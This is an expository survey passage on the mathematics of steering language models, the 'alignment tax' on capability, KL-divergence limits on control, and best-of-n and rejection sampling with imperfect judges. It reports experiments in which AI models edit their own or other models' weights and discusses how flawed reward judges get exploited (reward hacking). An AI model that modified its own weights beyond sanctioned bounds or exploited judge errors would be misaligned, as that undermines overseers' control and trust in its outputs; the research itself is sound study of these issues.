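In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, training can set the activation for each context to any values, whereas a real transformer has to compute them from the text. The vocabulary splits into equal groups, one for each concept, and each context contains words from only one group. A word is more likely to follow a context from its own group than a context from another group. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in its training data.

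Steering then multiplies the probability of each word z by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the total to 1, as in the earlier example with "the", "good" and "wonderful". M(z) is positive for words in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. As α increases, the probability p of a word changes at the rate

dp/dα = p (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over the model's current probabilities. M̄ itself rises at a rate equal to the variance of M, which is never negative. This proves the rise and fall described earlier, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a "bump".

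If F is the total probability of the target concept's words, its log-odds, log[F/(1 − F)], rise with α at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average outside it. This difference is always positive, so F rises with α, typically along an S-shaped curve. Wolf and colleagues' limit follows the same kind of curve, because 2F − 1 is the tanh of half the log-odds, which also explains their missing ½. The probabilities of most other concepts approach zero when steering is very strong in either direction.

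The result can be consistent with the work of Bas and Novak and of Wu and colleagues, even though they found that the target behaviour peaks and then declines, because F only counts words. A model that writes "wonderful" a hundred times has a high F for cheerfulness, but a judge looking for a cheerful answer to a question would mark it down.

### Why the best strength varies with the prompt

M(z) is the same for every prompt, but the starting probabilities are not, so M̄ reaches a given value at different strengths.

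In the earlier example, "the", "good" and "wonderful" had M values of 0, 2 and 3 and starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. M̄ started at 0.21, and the probability of "good" peaked at a steering strength of 1.73. If a prompt already makes praise likely, with starting probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, M̄ starts at 1.8 and "good" peaks at a strength of only 0.23. Steering this second prompt at 1.73 raises "wonderful" to 65% and lowers "the" to 0.4%, whereas "the" still has 16% at that strength with the first prompt.

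Some of the loss measured at one fixed strength is therefore collateral, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt.

### Does steering always make predictions worse?

The simplified model also yields a theorem about cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the words that actually come next. Lower values mean better predictions. For small α, steering raises cross-entropy by about

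½α² × (the average variance of M)

where each context contributes the variance of M under its unsteered probabilities. There is no term in plain α, so the curve is a U with its lowest point at α = 0. In the first three-word example the exact increase is 0.002 nats at a strength of 0.1 and 0.009 at 0.2, about four times as much. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance".

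The conclusion follows from the assumption of perfect training. If a model already gives every word its true probability, any other set of probabilities predicts the text worse on average. This is true whether steering, a prompt, fine-tuning or a random edit changes the probabilities, so the loss isn't specific to steering.

The proof also shows that a little steering can reduce the loss when training is imperfect. The slope of the cross-entropy curve at α = 0 is the average M under the model's probabilities minus the average M under the true ones. Perfect training makes these averages equal. Suppose instead that the model gives "wonderful" 2% and "the" 89%, but the true probabilities are 1% and 90%. The slope is then 0.03, so a small push away from the concept improves the predictions. Cross-entropy is lowest at a strength of about −0.06, where it is about 0.001 nats lower than without steering.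 The possible gain is small if the model is well trained.

Cross-entropy on ordinary text is also an imperfect measure of capability, because an increase in it partly reflects the behavioural change itself. A model steered to be cheerful will predict gloomy news reports less well, but it may still do arithmetic as well as before.

### The limit of very strong steering

One of the results applies to real transformers, and it proves the earlier point that a very long steering vector swamps the prompt. Because each layer rescales its input, what it adds to the residual stream stays within fixed bounds. After a final rescaling, the word scores therefore approach those of the steering vector alone:

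scores → W · norm(v)

W is the matrix that produces the word scores, and norm is the rescaling step. For very negative α, −v replaces v. On a balanced four-option test, the model would then score about 25%. This matches Wolf and colleagues' limit of 1/N, but the model chooses the same letter every time rather than guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues' heavily clamped model similarly drifted towards option C.

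The limit also restricts Wolf and colleagues' first theorem. They infer from it that a large enough α produces the wanted behaviour against any adversarial prompt. This assumes that the change in the last activation keeps growing in proportion to α, but the final rescaling makes that change level off. They state the assumption only for coefficients that are "not too large".

### Tests on eleven models

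The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, sycophancy and mathematics. Most vectors came from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

The probabilities of individual words mostly rose and fell as predicted, and a few kept rising. At a strength of 200, the most likely words for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". In early layers, the dominant words were often unrelated to the concept.

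The researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The results usually followed an S-shaped curve. One exception was a curve for evil, which rose early and then dipped because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions removed most of the dip. Under the standard instructions, the judge counted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense, so these curves don't show that strong steering produces usable answers.

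Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around zero steering strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths, as the limit predicts. MMLU scores for the evil vector also fell as the strength increased. These results support the general shape, but they don't settle whether the minimum is exactly at zero, since a minimum as close to zero as −0.06 would look much the same.

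### Which kind of necessity do the theorems support?

Only the cross-entropy theorem supports the claim that every intervention, however gentle, reduces some capability. It proves this only for a perfect predictor, with capability defined as predicting the training text. Real models aren't perfect predictors, and Xu and colleagues found that slight steering sometimes raised utility. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't support the claim, because its upper limit on correct answers starts above the model's original level.

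The second claim was that every method reduces capability once control is strong enough. If "strong" means a large α, the limiting result proves this for adding a fixed vector to a transformer, as long as the task requires reading the prompt. If it means a large change in behaviour, whether the claim holds depends on the vector. Suppose we want to move B from −0.5 to at least 0.9. The required strength is inversely proportional to Δλ, and the damage depends on that strength times λσβ, so λ cancels and only the ratio of Δ to σβ matters. This ratio compares how well the push separates wanted from unwanted answers with how much it disturbs everything else.

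Whether the theorem forces a loss depends on which of Wolf and colleagues' fitted values are used. With Δλ = 6 and λσβ = 0.33, the push requires a strength of only 0.67, and the theorem forces no loss. With Δλ = 1 and λσβ = 0.66, it requires a strength of about 4. If k = ½ and ε = 0, a model that started at 80% accuracy can then be right at most 64% of the time.

For ordinary capabilities, neither set of theorems supports the last claim, that even the best possible method must lose something. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning makes many small changes across several behaviours and need not add the random noise that their limit depends on. Their theorem also assumes that the push favours neither right nor wrong answers. If a behaviour's direction partly lines up with giving correct answers, that assumption fails, and a small push towards the behaviour could make the model more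 accurate.

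## When would control cost nothing, or even help?

Steering would leave a model's capability intact if it could produce the desired behaviour without moving the model's activations in any direction that harms its other abilities. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns this idea into a geometric theory. An alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers make it behave as they want. Researchers have usually measured it as a drop in benchmark scores, but Young derives the behaviour–capability frontier from the angle between two directions.

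### Behaviour and capability as directions

The theory looks at activations at a single layer. A vector v of length 1 points in the direction that brings out the behaviour. (Young writes about safety, but the mathematics is the same for any behaviour.) A second vector c, also of length 1, points in the direction that raises a capability fastest, such as the score on an arithmetic test. An intervention moves the activation by a vector δ, which changes the behaviour and the capability by

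ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

These first-order estimates include only the part of each change that is proportional to the push. A budget B limits the length of δ. It stands in for the KL divergence penalty that developers often use in alignment training to keep a model close to the original.

Let α be the angle between v and c. (In earlier sections, α was the steering strength.) The vector v then has a component cos α along c and a component sin α at right angles to c. If a push changes capability by ΔC, its component along c is ΔC, and this part contributes ΔC cos α to the behaviour. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest of the push has a length of at most √(B² − ΔC²). It does most for the behaviour when it follows the part of v at right angles to c, where each unit of length contributes sin α. The largest possible gain in behaviour is therefore

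ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose that the behaviour and the capability partly conflict, with an angle of 120° between them. Then cos α is −0.5 and sin α is 0.866, and the frontier runs through these points:

| Change in capability | Largest gain in behaviour |
|---|---|
| −0.50B | 1.00B |
| −0.25B | 0.96B |
| 0 | 0.87B |
| +0.25B | 0.71B |
| +0.50B | 0.50B |

Pushing straight along v gives the largest gain in the behaviour, B, but lowers capability by 0.5B. Tilting the push until it is at right angles to c keeps 0.866B of the gain with no first-order loss of capability, so the 0.5B loss adds only the last 13% of the gain. Tilting it further improves both the behaviour and capability, even though their directions conflict.

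Lengthening the push at right angles to c to 1.155B recovers the missing 13% and raises the behaviour by the full B. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so the longer push increases it by about a third. On this theory, a steering vector that damages arithmetic usually does so as a side effect of pointing in a poor direction.

With one capability, a first-order loss is unavoidable only at 180°, where v points exactly away from c. The rule against answering questions about doses is an example if the capability is the score on those same questions, because the model loses a possible mark with every extra question it declines.

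### A squared angle has no sign

Young summarises the conflict in a single number, the tax rate:

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

C is the capability subspace, which contains every direction that some combination of the capability directions can produce. P_C v is the part of v that lies in this subspace. The largest gain that leaves every listed capability unchanged, to first order, is

B√(1 − τ)

With one capability, τ is cos²α. At 120° that is 0.25, which gives the 0.866B from the table.

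But squaring the cosine discards its sign, so an angle of 60° also gives τ = 0.25. At 60°, a push of length B along v raises the behaviour by B and the capability by 0.5B, so there is no trade-off, although someone who knew only the tax rate would expect one.

Young makes this mistake when describing the extremes. The paper calls angles near zero the "entangled regime", in which a gain in safety reduces capability by nearly the same amount. But its formula gives ΔS = ΔC at zero degrees, so safety and capability increase together. The one-for-one loss occurs at 180°. Elsewhere the paper does allow for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety.

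Users usually only need a capability not to fall, which is a weaker requirement than keeping it exactly the same. With one capability, the largest gain under this requirement is B when the angle α is at most 90° and B sin α when it is larger.

### Several capabilities or behaviours at once

The difference between "unchanged" and "no worse" becomes much larger with several capabilities. For example, the directions of two similar capabilities, c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.98, 0.17), are ten degrees apart. The behaviour v = (0, −1) is at right angles to c₁ and nearly so to c₂, so the separate tax rates are 0 and 0.03. Together, though, the two capabilities span the plane, so τ is 1 and no push in the plane can change the behaviour while keeping both capabilities exactly fixed.

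Yet the push (0.17B, −0.98B) achieves 98% of the largest possible gain while improving the first capability and leaving the second unchanged. A tax rate of 1 therefore doesn't prove that control must reduce capability. To first order, a loss is unavoidable only if v points exactly opposite to c₁, c₂ or some mixture of the two. The same rule holds for more than two capabilities.

A gain from steering toward one behaviour can also cancel a loss from steering toward another. Suppose the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are at right angles, and their cosines with the direction for a reasoning capability are 0.5 and −0.5. A push of length B toward harmlessness alone lowers reasoning by 0.5B. A push of the same length midway between the two behaviours gives 0.71B of each and leaves reasoning unchanged.

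Young concludes that protecting a capability can ease the conflict between two behaviours. This is true only if we measure each gain as a share of what the constraint still allows. In absolute terms, a constraint can't create new options, and in this example the most that both behaviours can gain equally is 0.71B with or without the constraint.

### Does control get cheaper in larger models?

Some of the overlap between a behaviour and a capability may be an accident of limited space, since a model has more features than dimensions. Young calls this overlap incidental. Other overlap is intrinsic, because the training data or the tasks themselves connect the two. (Intrinsic overlap is different from intrinsic loss, as will become clear.)

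In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. Adding this up over m′ capabilities that overlap with the behaviour only by accident gives Young's scaling law:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

Suppose τ₀, the contribution of intrinsic overlap, is zero. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, protecting 100 capabilities then gives a tax rate of 0.024 and a loss-free gain of 0.99B, while protecting 2,048 gives a tax rate of 0.5 and a loss-free gain of 0.71B. Doubling the width halves the tax rate if the number of capabilities stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if that number also doubles. A wider model probably has more capabilities, though the theory includes no way to count them.

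Intrinsic overlap remains at any width. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which may draw on the same model of the reader's beliefs as manipulation, and chemistry, where the knowledge needed for homework may also help someone make a dangerous compound. But this overlap doesn't have to produce an intrinsic loss. At a cosine of −0.5, 87% of the behaviour is still available without a first-order loss of capability, however the overlap arose. A model can also know chemistry and decline to help with a dangerous synthesis, though that rule depends on the request, which a single fixed push can't take into account.

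The formula for incidental overlap assumes that models pack their features at random. Shone and Dunlap's finding that unrelated concepts rarely share a neuron gives some reason to doubt this. So does an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B and judged that roughly nine in ten did mainly one thing, while 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If features are this well separated, incidental overlap may be smaller than the scaling law predicts. However, the audit examined individual neurons, and features could still overlap in the residual stream, where the results of every layer share the same few thousand numbers.

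The scaling law also can't explain why strong steering usually lowers scores. A random overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, so incidental overlap should raise a capability about as often as it lowers it. Something other than first-order overlap therefore probably causes much of the damage.

Evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models tolerated steering better under Auto Steer and in Braun and colleagues' summaries, but large and small models differ in depth, training and relative steering strength as well as in width. Siu and colleagues found more unintended change in social behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, though those models come from different families. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a given overlap with the refusal direction had a larger effect on safety in larger models. If that is common, a smaller overlap could do as much damage in a wider model. A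 clean comparison would use one model family, produce the same behavioural change at every size, and measure the loss of capability.

### Testing the theory's assumptions

Young reports no experiments but lists earlier results that fit the theory, including the success of null-space policy optimisation, a training method that tries to avoid directions used by other capabilities. Young doesn't count these results as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. Young proposes measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models. A rate that falls as models get wider would indicate incidental overlap, and a rate that levels off above zero would indicate intrinsic overlap.

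Li and colleagues' work on refusal comes close to testing the central idea. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety, but removing the shared component undid only a small part of that effect. So an angle can be useful for predicting a problem even when it is little help in fixing it.

The theory assumes that behaviour and capability change linearly with the strength of the push. Young replies that, even in a non-linear network, the gradient of a test score gives the right response to a small enough push. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how small the push must be. Hewitt's vector brings out a different task at each of four strengths, which shows that a single direction can have entirely different effects at larger strengths. An angle measured near zero strength would not predict those effects.

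Even without such surprises, a first-order theory leaves out curvature. Suppose that a push of length t changes a test score by

2t cos α − ½t²

percentage points. The first term is the overlap that Young's theory describes, and the second is damage that grows with the square of the push.

| Length of push | α = 60° | α = 90° | α = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
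| 4 | −4 | −8 | −12 |

At 90° the push causes no first-order loss of capability, yet at a length of 4 it lowers capability by eight points. At 60° a gentle push raises capability, but a strong one lowers it. The absence of a first-order loss therefore protects capability only when the push is gentle, and bringing a behaviour to its ceiling may take a much stronger one.

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that defences against losing safety during fine-tuning fail because they ignore curvature. The directions in weight space on which safety depends can shift during training, so a defence has to track them instead of protecting only the original ones.

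The budget is another simplification. It treats all directions as equally costly, whereas the Fisher information gives each direction its own cost in KL divergence. Young shows that the same formulas hold after a change of coordinates, but the change alters the angles. Suppose v = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the Fisher information is

F = [1.33, 0.67; 0.67, 1.33]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. The push that gains the most behaviour for a given KL divergence then points along (1, −0.5), which lowers the capability. In the new coordinates, the angle between behaviour and capability is 120°. A researcher who finds a cosine of zero between two vectors has therefore not shown that the most efficient push will be free.

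The gain is also loss-free only for the capabilities on the list. Raj's settings kept the drop on three benchmarks within the allowed 3 points but still lost about 10 points on GSM8K. Adding GSM8K to the list would protect it, but each addition either raises the tax rate or leaves it unchanged. Young's theory also doesn't cover the worst case, because it analyses the average effect of a push over many inputs. Young expects that keeping a model safe under adversarial prompts would reduce capability more than keeping it safe on average.

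### Why training leaves room for improvement

Training could miss a small push that would make a model more capable, because it minimises a particular loss, usually a measure of how badly the model predicts text or scores on the training tasks. A benchmark measures something else, often with different prompts, sampling settings and length limits.

At a minimum of the training loss, the slope is zero, so a small change of size t to the model's parameters raises the loss only in proportion to t². The benchmark score usually peaks elsewhere, so its slope at this minimum is not zero, and a change in the right direction raises the score in proportion to t. If t is small enough, the gain in benchmark score is much larger than the rise in training loss. The same reasoning applies to a fixed vector added to the activations, because it acts like one more adjustable constant in the layer.

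Steering could make even a perfect predictor of text better at some tasks. Suppose 5% of the sums in its training text are wrong. A model that matches the text exactly will also get 5% wrong when it draws its answers at random. Steering it towards careful writing could make it better at arithmetic, though worse at predicting the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem about perfect training allows this, because what it rules out is better prediction of the training text.

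Small errors in prediction can also cause large errors in long answers. Suppose each token carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a loop the model never escapes. In an answer of 32,768 tokens, the chance of getting stuck is 96%. Reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000 per token cuts that chance to 28%. A change this small would barely affect the average loss per token, but it could determine whether the model ever gives an answer.

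### Steering a small model out of loops

Loops of this kind explain the large gain in mathematics from GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave Astra access to the small model's weights and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without training it. According to the later analysis by Wang and colleagues, they mentioned looping in the prompt as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it.

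*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the edit step by step. Astra began by writing eight short texts in four pairs. In each pair, one text showed productive reasoning and the other showed the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra averaged the small model's activations over the looping texts, subtracted their average over the productive texts, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a loop direction u, in much the same way as CAA.

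Astra then edited two layers so that they would push against u. Part of each layer multiplies a list of internal values hⱼ by the columns wⱼ of a matrix and adds the total to the residual stream. Astra changed some of these columns by the rule

wⱼ → wⱼ − k(u · wⱼ)u

With k = 1, a column no longer adds anything along the loop direction. With k = 6, it pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. The edited layer now adds an extra term to the residual stream:

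(a · h)u, where aⱼ = −k(u · wⱼ) for an edited column and 0 for the others

The direction u never changes, but the strength a · h depends on what the model is processing, so Wang and colleagues classify the edit as steering, although Astra made it by changing weights.

Astra compared several versions on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Editing every column of the two matrices raised this to 33% at k = 1, 43% at k = 2 and 48% at k = 3, so each increase added less than the one before. A random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used k = 6 on only 64 columns in each layer, 0.016% of the model's weights, and reached 55%. The benchmark results were:

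| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

These gains show that not every intervention reduces capability. The random direction had little effect, so the gain came from the choice of direction, not from disturbing the model in general. In Young's terms, the angle between "stop looping" and "solve the problem" is well below 90°.

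However, the gain depends on how many wrong answers the fault was causing. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, stresses that the edit removes an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, accuracy rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. In Qwen, looping was both the target behaviour and the main source of wrong answers, so we can't assume that a vector for cheerfulness or sycophancy would bring a similar benefit.

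A large gain can also hide some loss. Before the edit, the model finished only 7% of its answers on MATH-500. After the edit, it finished about 67%, and 48% of all answers were correct, so at least 19% were finished but wrong. The newly finished problems may have been too hard for the model, or the edit may have damaged some of its reasoning. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because the unedited model so rarely reached an answer to compare.

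Barry's own method reduces the opportunity for such damage. It uses linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints, to choose a. One constraint requires a minimum push away from u on looping tokens, and another keeps the push close to zero on productive ones. With Astra's direction, this changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and, in Barry's tests, scored 51.7% on MATH-500 against 50.9%. IFEval was slightly lower, at 59.7% against 61.9%. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require a strong push while the model is reasoning well.

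Wang and colleagues also improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets the strength. They found that short synthetic texts were a substantially better source for u than the model's real answers. The advantage was modest in Barry's tests. A direction from real answers scored 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points less than Astra's direction with the same method.

It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit, or whether steering was the easiest fix. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each limit on how often it could test the small model. With 50 tests it produced the edit described above, but with 25 it reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. They also didn't compare the edit with other sampling settings that might stop the loops. An easier fix would make the edit less useful, but steering would still have raised accuracy.

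### Smaller gains in stronger models

A larger model has since improved itself by editing its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and tools for testing changes. They did not let it use gradients or training. One tool weakened a weight matrix's output along a chosen direction, the same operation as Astra's with k at or below 1.

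The first eight sessions that ended with a check on reserved problems had mixed results. In the best one, the model's edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems with eight answers to each, a gain far larger than chance would explain. Fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering, and the edited model solved it. Another session gained about four points, and in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit.

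Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve any of the problems in its own tests. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results show which models could find a helpful edit. They don't measure how much capability the same push removes at each size, but they do show how easily a badly chosen edit can destroy a model's abilities.

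Ordinary steering sometimes raises scores too, but the evidence is weaker. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5 points on GSM8K at the lowest clamp O'Brien and colleagues tested, and 2 to 6 points under each of Goyal and Daumé's five methods. But those five gains were measured against the same baseline, so they could all have come from the unsteered model scoring low by chance, and a test of 500 questions is too small to rule that out.

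## How far must a model's outputs change to change its behaviour?

The theorems so far describe pushes on a model's activations. To find limits that also cover prompting, fine-tuning and output selection, we can ignore the model's internals and look only at its answers. For a given prompt, a model gives some probability to every complete answer it could write. Any method of control replaces these original probabilities, P, with new ones, Q. KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

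KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)]

The sum runs over every possible answer y. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and an instruction makes it always answer yes, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

### The smallest change that produces a behaviour

Say that a model is cheerful in a share p₀ of its answers and we want to raise that share to p. The probability of an answer is the probability of its group (cheerful or not) times its probability within the group. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence splits into

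KL(Q‖P) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] + pK₁ + (1 − p)K₂

K₁ is the divergence among the cheerful answers, and K₂ is the divergence among the others. Neither can be negative, so the sum of the first two terms is the smallest divergence any method can achieve. Raising the share of cheerful answers from 10% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), which is 1.76 nats.

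Slightly changing how often a model shows a behaviour takes very little KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. Raising a behaviour's probability from 10% to 20% takes 0.04 nats. Making a rare behaviour common takes more, such as 3.82 nats to go from 1% to 90%.

The minimum requires both K₁ and K₂ to be zero. The control then makes every cheerful answer nine times as likely and every other answer a ninth as likely. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) applies the same principle to several requirements at once, for example that every text be about sports and that half mention a female character.

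### What reweighting does to accuracy

If cheerful answers are right as often as the others, this reweighting leaves accuracy unchanged. In general, accuracy changes by

(p − p₀)(a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ is the accuracy of the cheerful answers and a₂ that of the rest. If these are 80% and 90%, going from 10% cheerful to 90% lowers accuracy from 89% to 81%. If they are the other way round, accuracy rises by the same eight points.

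But the behaviour doesn't require this loss. Some cheerful answers are right, and a method could favour them:

| Change to the answers | Cheerful | Correct | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 89% | 0 |
| Reweight the two groups only | 90% | 81% | 1.76 |
| Also favour correct cheerful answers | 90% | 89% | 1.78 |
| Keep only correct cheerful answers | 100% | 100% | 2.53 |

An extra 0.02 nats recovers all the lost accuracy. The method in the last row moves furthest from the original model and has the best results, but it requires a way to identify correct answers.

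Favouring correct answers can't help when the behaviour excludes all of them. In that case every correct answer falls within the share 1 − p that doesn't show the behaviour, so accuracy on the question can't exceed 1 − p. If the original model was right with probability a, the intrinsic loss is at least

a − (1 − p)

whenever this is positive. Take the rule against answering questions about doses, and a model that gives the right paracetamol dose 95% of the time. If it follows the rule 90% of the time, it loses at least 85 points on that question, and if it always follows the rule it loses all 95.

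If at least one answer is both correct and permitted, the intrinsic loss on that question is zero, because a model that always gave that answer would satisfy both demands. A particular model may still be unable to find it. For example, a rule to reply in one word, with no working, permits the correct answer to a sum, but a small model may need the working to get the sum right.

### Sampling until an answer passes

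Rejection sampling reaches the minimum divergence exactly. It draws an answer from the original model, has a judge (a person or program) check whether the answer shows the behaviour, and draws again if it doesn't. The accepted answers keep their original proportions, so K₁ is zero. If the judge also checks correctness, the method produces the last row of the table.

So a model can be controlled without losing accuracy if a reliable judge can recognise the desired behaviour and the model can still give a correct answer while showing it. This control takes extra computation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the judge accepts a share w of the original answers, the method needs 1/w draws on average and its divergence is ln(1/w). The average is ten draws if the judge accepts 10% of answers and a million if it accepts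 one in a million, which is a loss of capability if speed counts as one.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the number of attempts needed. They wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" from Gemma 2B, which produced one in about 0.23% of attempts. They trained the model to imitate the texts that contained the word, then filtered its new output so that every accepted text still contained it. The acceptance rate rose to 41.6%.

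Imitation is never perfect, so the filtered texts no longer match the ideal distribution exactly. Writing G for the ideal, A for the trained model and A′ for its accepted answers, Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(G‖A) = KL(G‖A′) + ln(1/acceptance rate)

Better imitation therefore lowers an upper bound on both the distortion and the waiting time. A prompt asking for the word also raised the acceptance rate, without any training, but it distorted the texts much more. The prompted texts resembled one another, and "amazing" tended to come near the beginning. The filter can't correct this, because it only checks whether the word is there. Kim and colleagues compared distributions and ran no capability benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the prompted model did worse at any task.

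Banning words one token at a time can also change a model's outputs more than the rule requires. Suppose a model writes "not bad" 45% of the time, "not good" 5% and "very good" 50%, and the rule bans "bad". Rejection sampling gives "very good" 91% of the time and "not good" 9%. If we instead block "bad" only when the model is about to write it, the model has already written "not" half the time and must continue with "good". Unfavourable reviews then rise from 5% to 50%, and the divergence from the original model is 1.15 nats, compared with 0.60 for rejection sampling.

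Training can't always teach a model to produce the ideal distribution directly. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (an unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly), some models and rules have an ideal distribution that no efficient token-by-token model can match exactly. The proof uses a rule that accepts only valid solutions to a hard puzzle. Checking a solution is quick, but a model that wrote only valid solutions would have to solve the puzzle as it wrote. The theorem doesn't rule out close approximations, and a rule about tone is a much easier case.

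### Best-of-n

Rejection sampling can run for a long time. Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of draws in advance: the model writes n answers and a judge picks the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no judge, the chance of getting at least one cheerful answer is

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ

If 10% of the original answers are cheerful, 22 draws are enough to make 90% of the selected answers cheerful. If the judge breaks ties at random, the divergence is also the minimum possible, 1.76 nats.

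For judges that give finer scores, researchers long used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all the original model's answers on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n random answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. Averaging ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many answers are drawn, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula and the true divergence agree closely when no single answer is likely and n is small enough that repeats are rare. They differ most when a model keeps giving the same few replies, as it does to "What is the capital of France?" Earlier studies therefore overstated how far best-of-n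 moves a model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the proof to judges that can give two answers the same score.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The argument from rejection sampling needs a reliable judge, and real ones accept some bad answers. If a model is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

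0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

Drawing more samples doesn't remove this ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. When they counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Best-of-n can do worse than level off, because it looks for the highest score, and the highest score may belong to an answer that the judge has badly overrated. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe this as a race between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher average (μ₁ > μ₂) but wrong ones the wider spread (σ₂ > σ₁), more draws help at first and then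 hurt. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²]

With averages one point apart, that is about 7 draws if the spreads are 1 and 1.5, and about 270,000 if they are 1 and 1.2. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore make the problem irrelevant in practice.

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models (programs trained to score answers) on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell.

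Some loss from a faulty judge is unavoidable for any method that only samples from the model and consults the judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case such a method falls short of a target distribution's true quality by at least

¼√(Cε²)

Here ε² is the judge's average squared error on the original model's answers. C must be at least 16, and it is larger when the model rarely writes the target answers. If the model gives the target answers 1% of the time, C is 100, and an error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then mean a shortfall of 0.1. Huang and colleagues also designed a sampling method that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer. In both their proofs and their tests on school mathematics, this method avoids the eventual decline of best-of-n.

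Considering more candidates can still help when the judge is imperfect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models on 60 combinations of task and judge error. Going from 1 to 75 candidate actions raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 49.8% with a perfect judge and to 47.0% with faulty ones. In one group of tasks, however, the rate fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

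### How much reward a given divergence allows

Many behaviours come in degrees, so researchers score them with a reward r and ask how far its average can rise for a given KL divergence. Experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggested that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Mroueh proved that this is a ceiling:

gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

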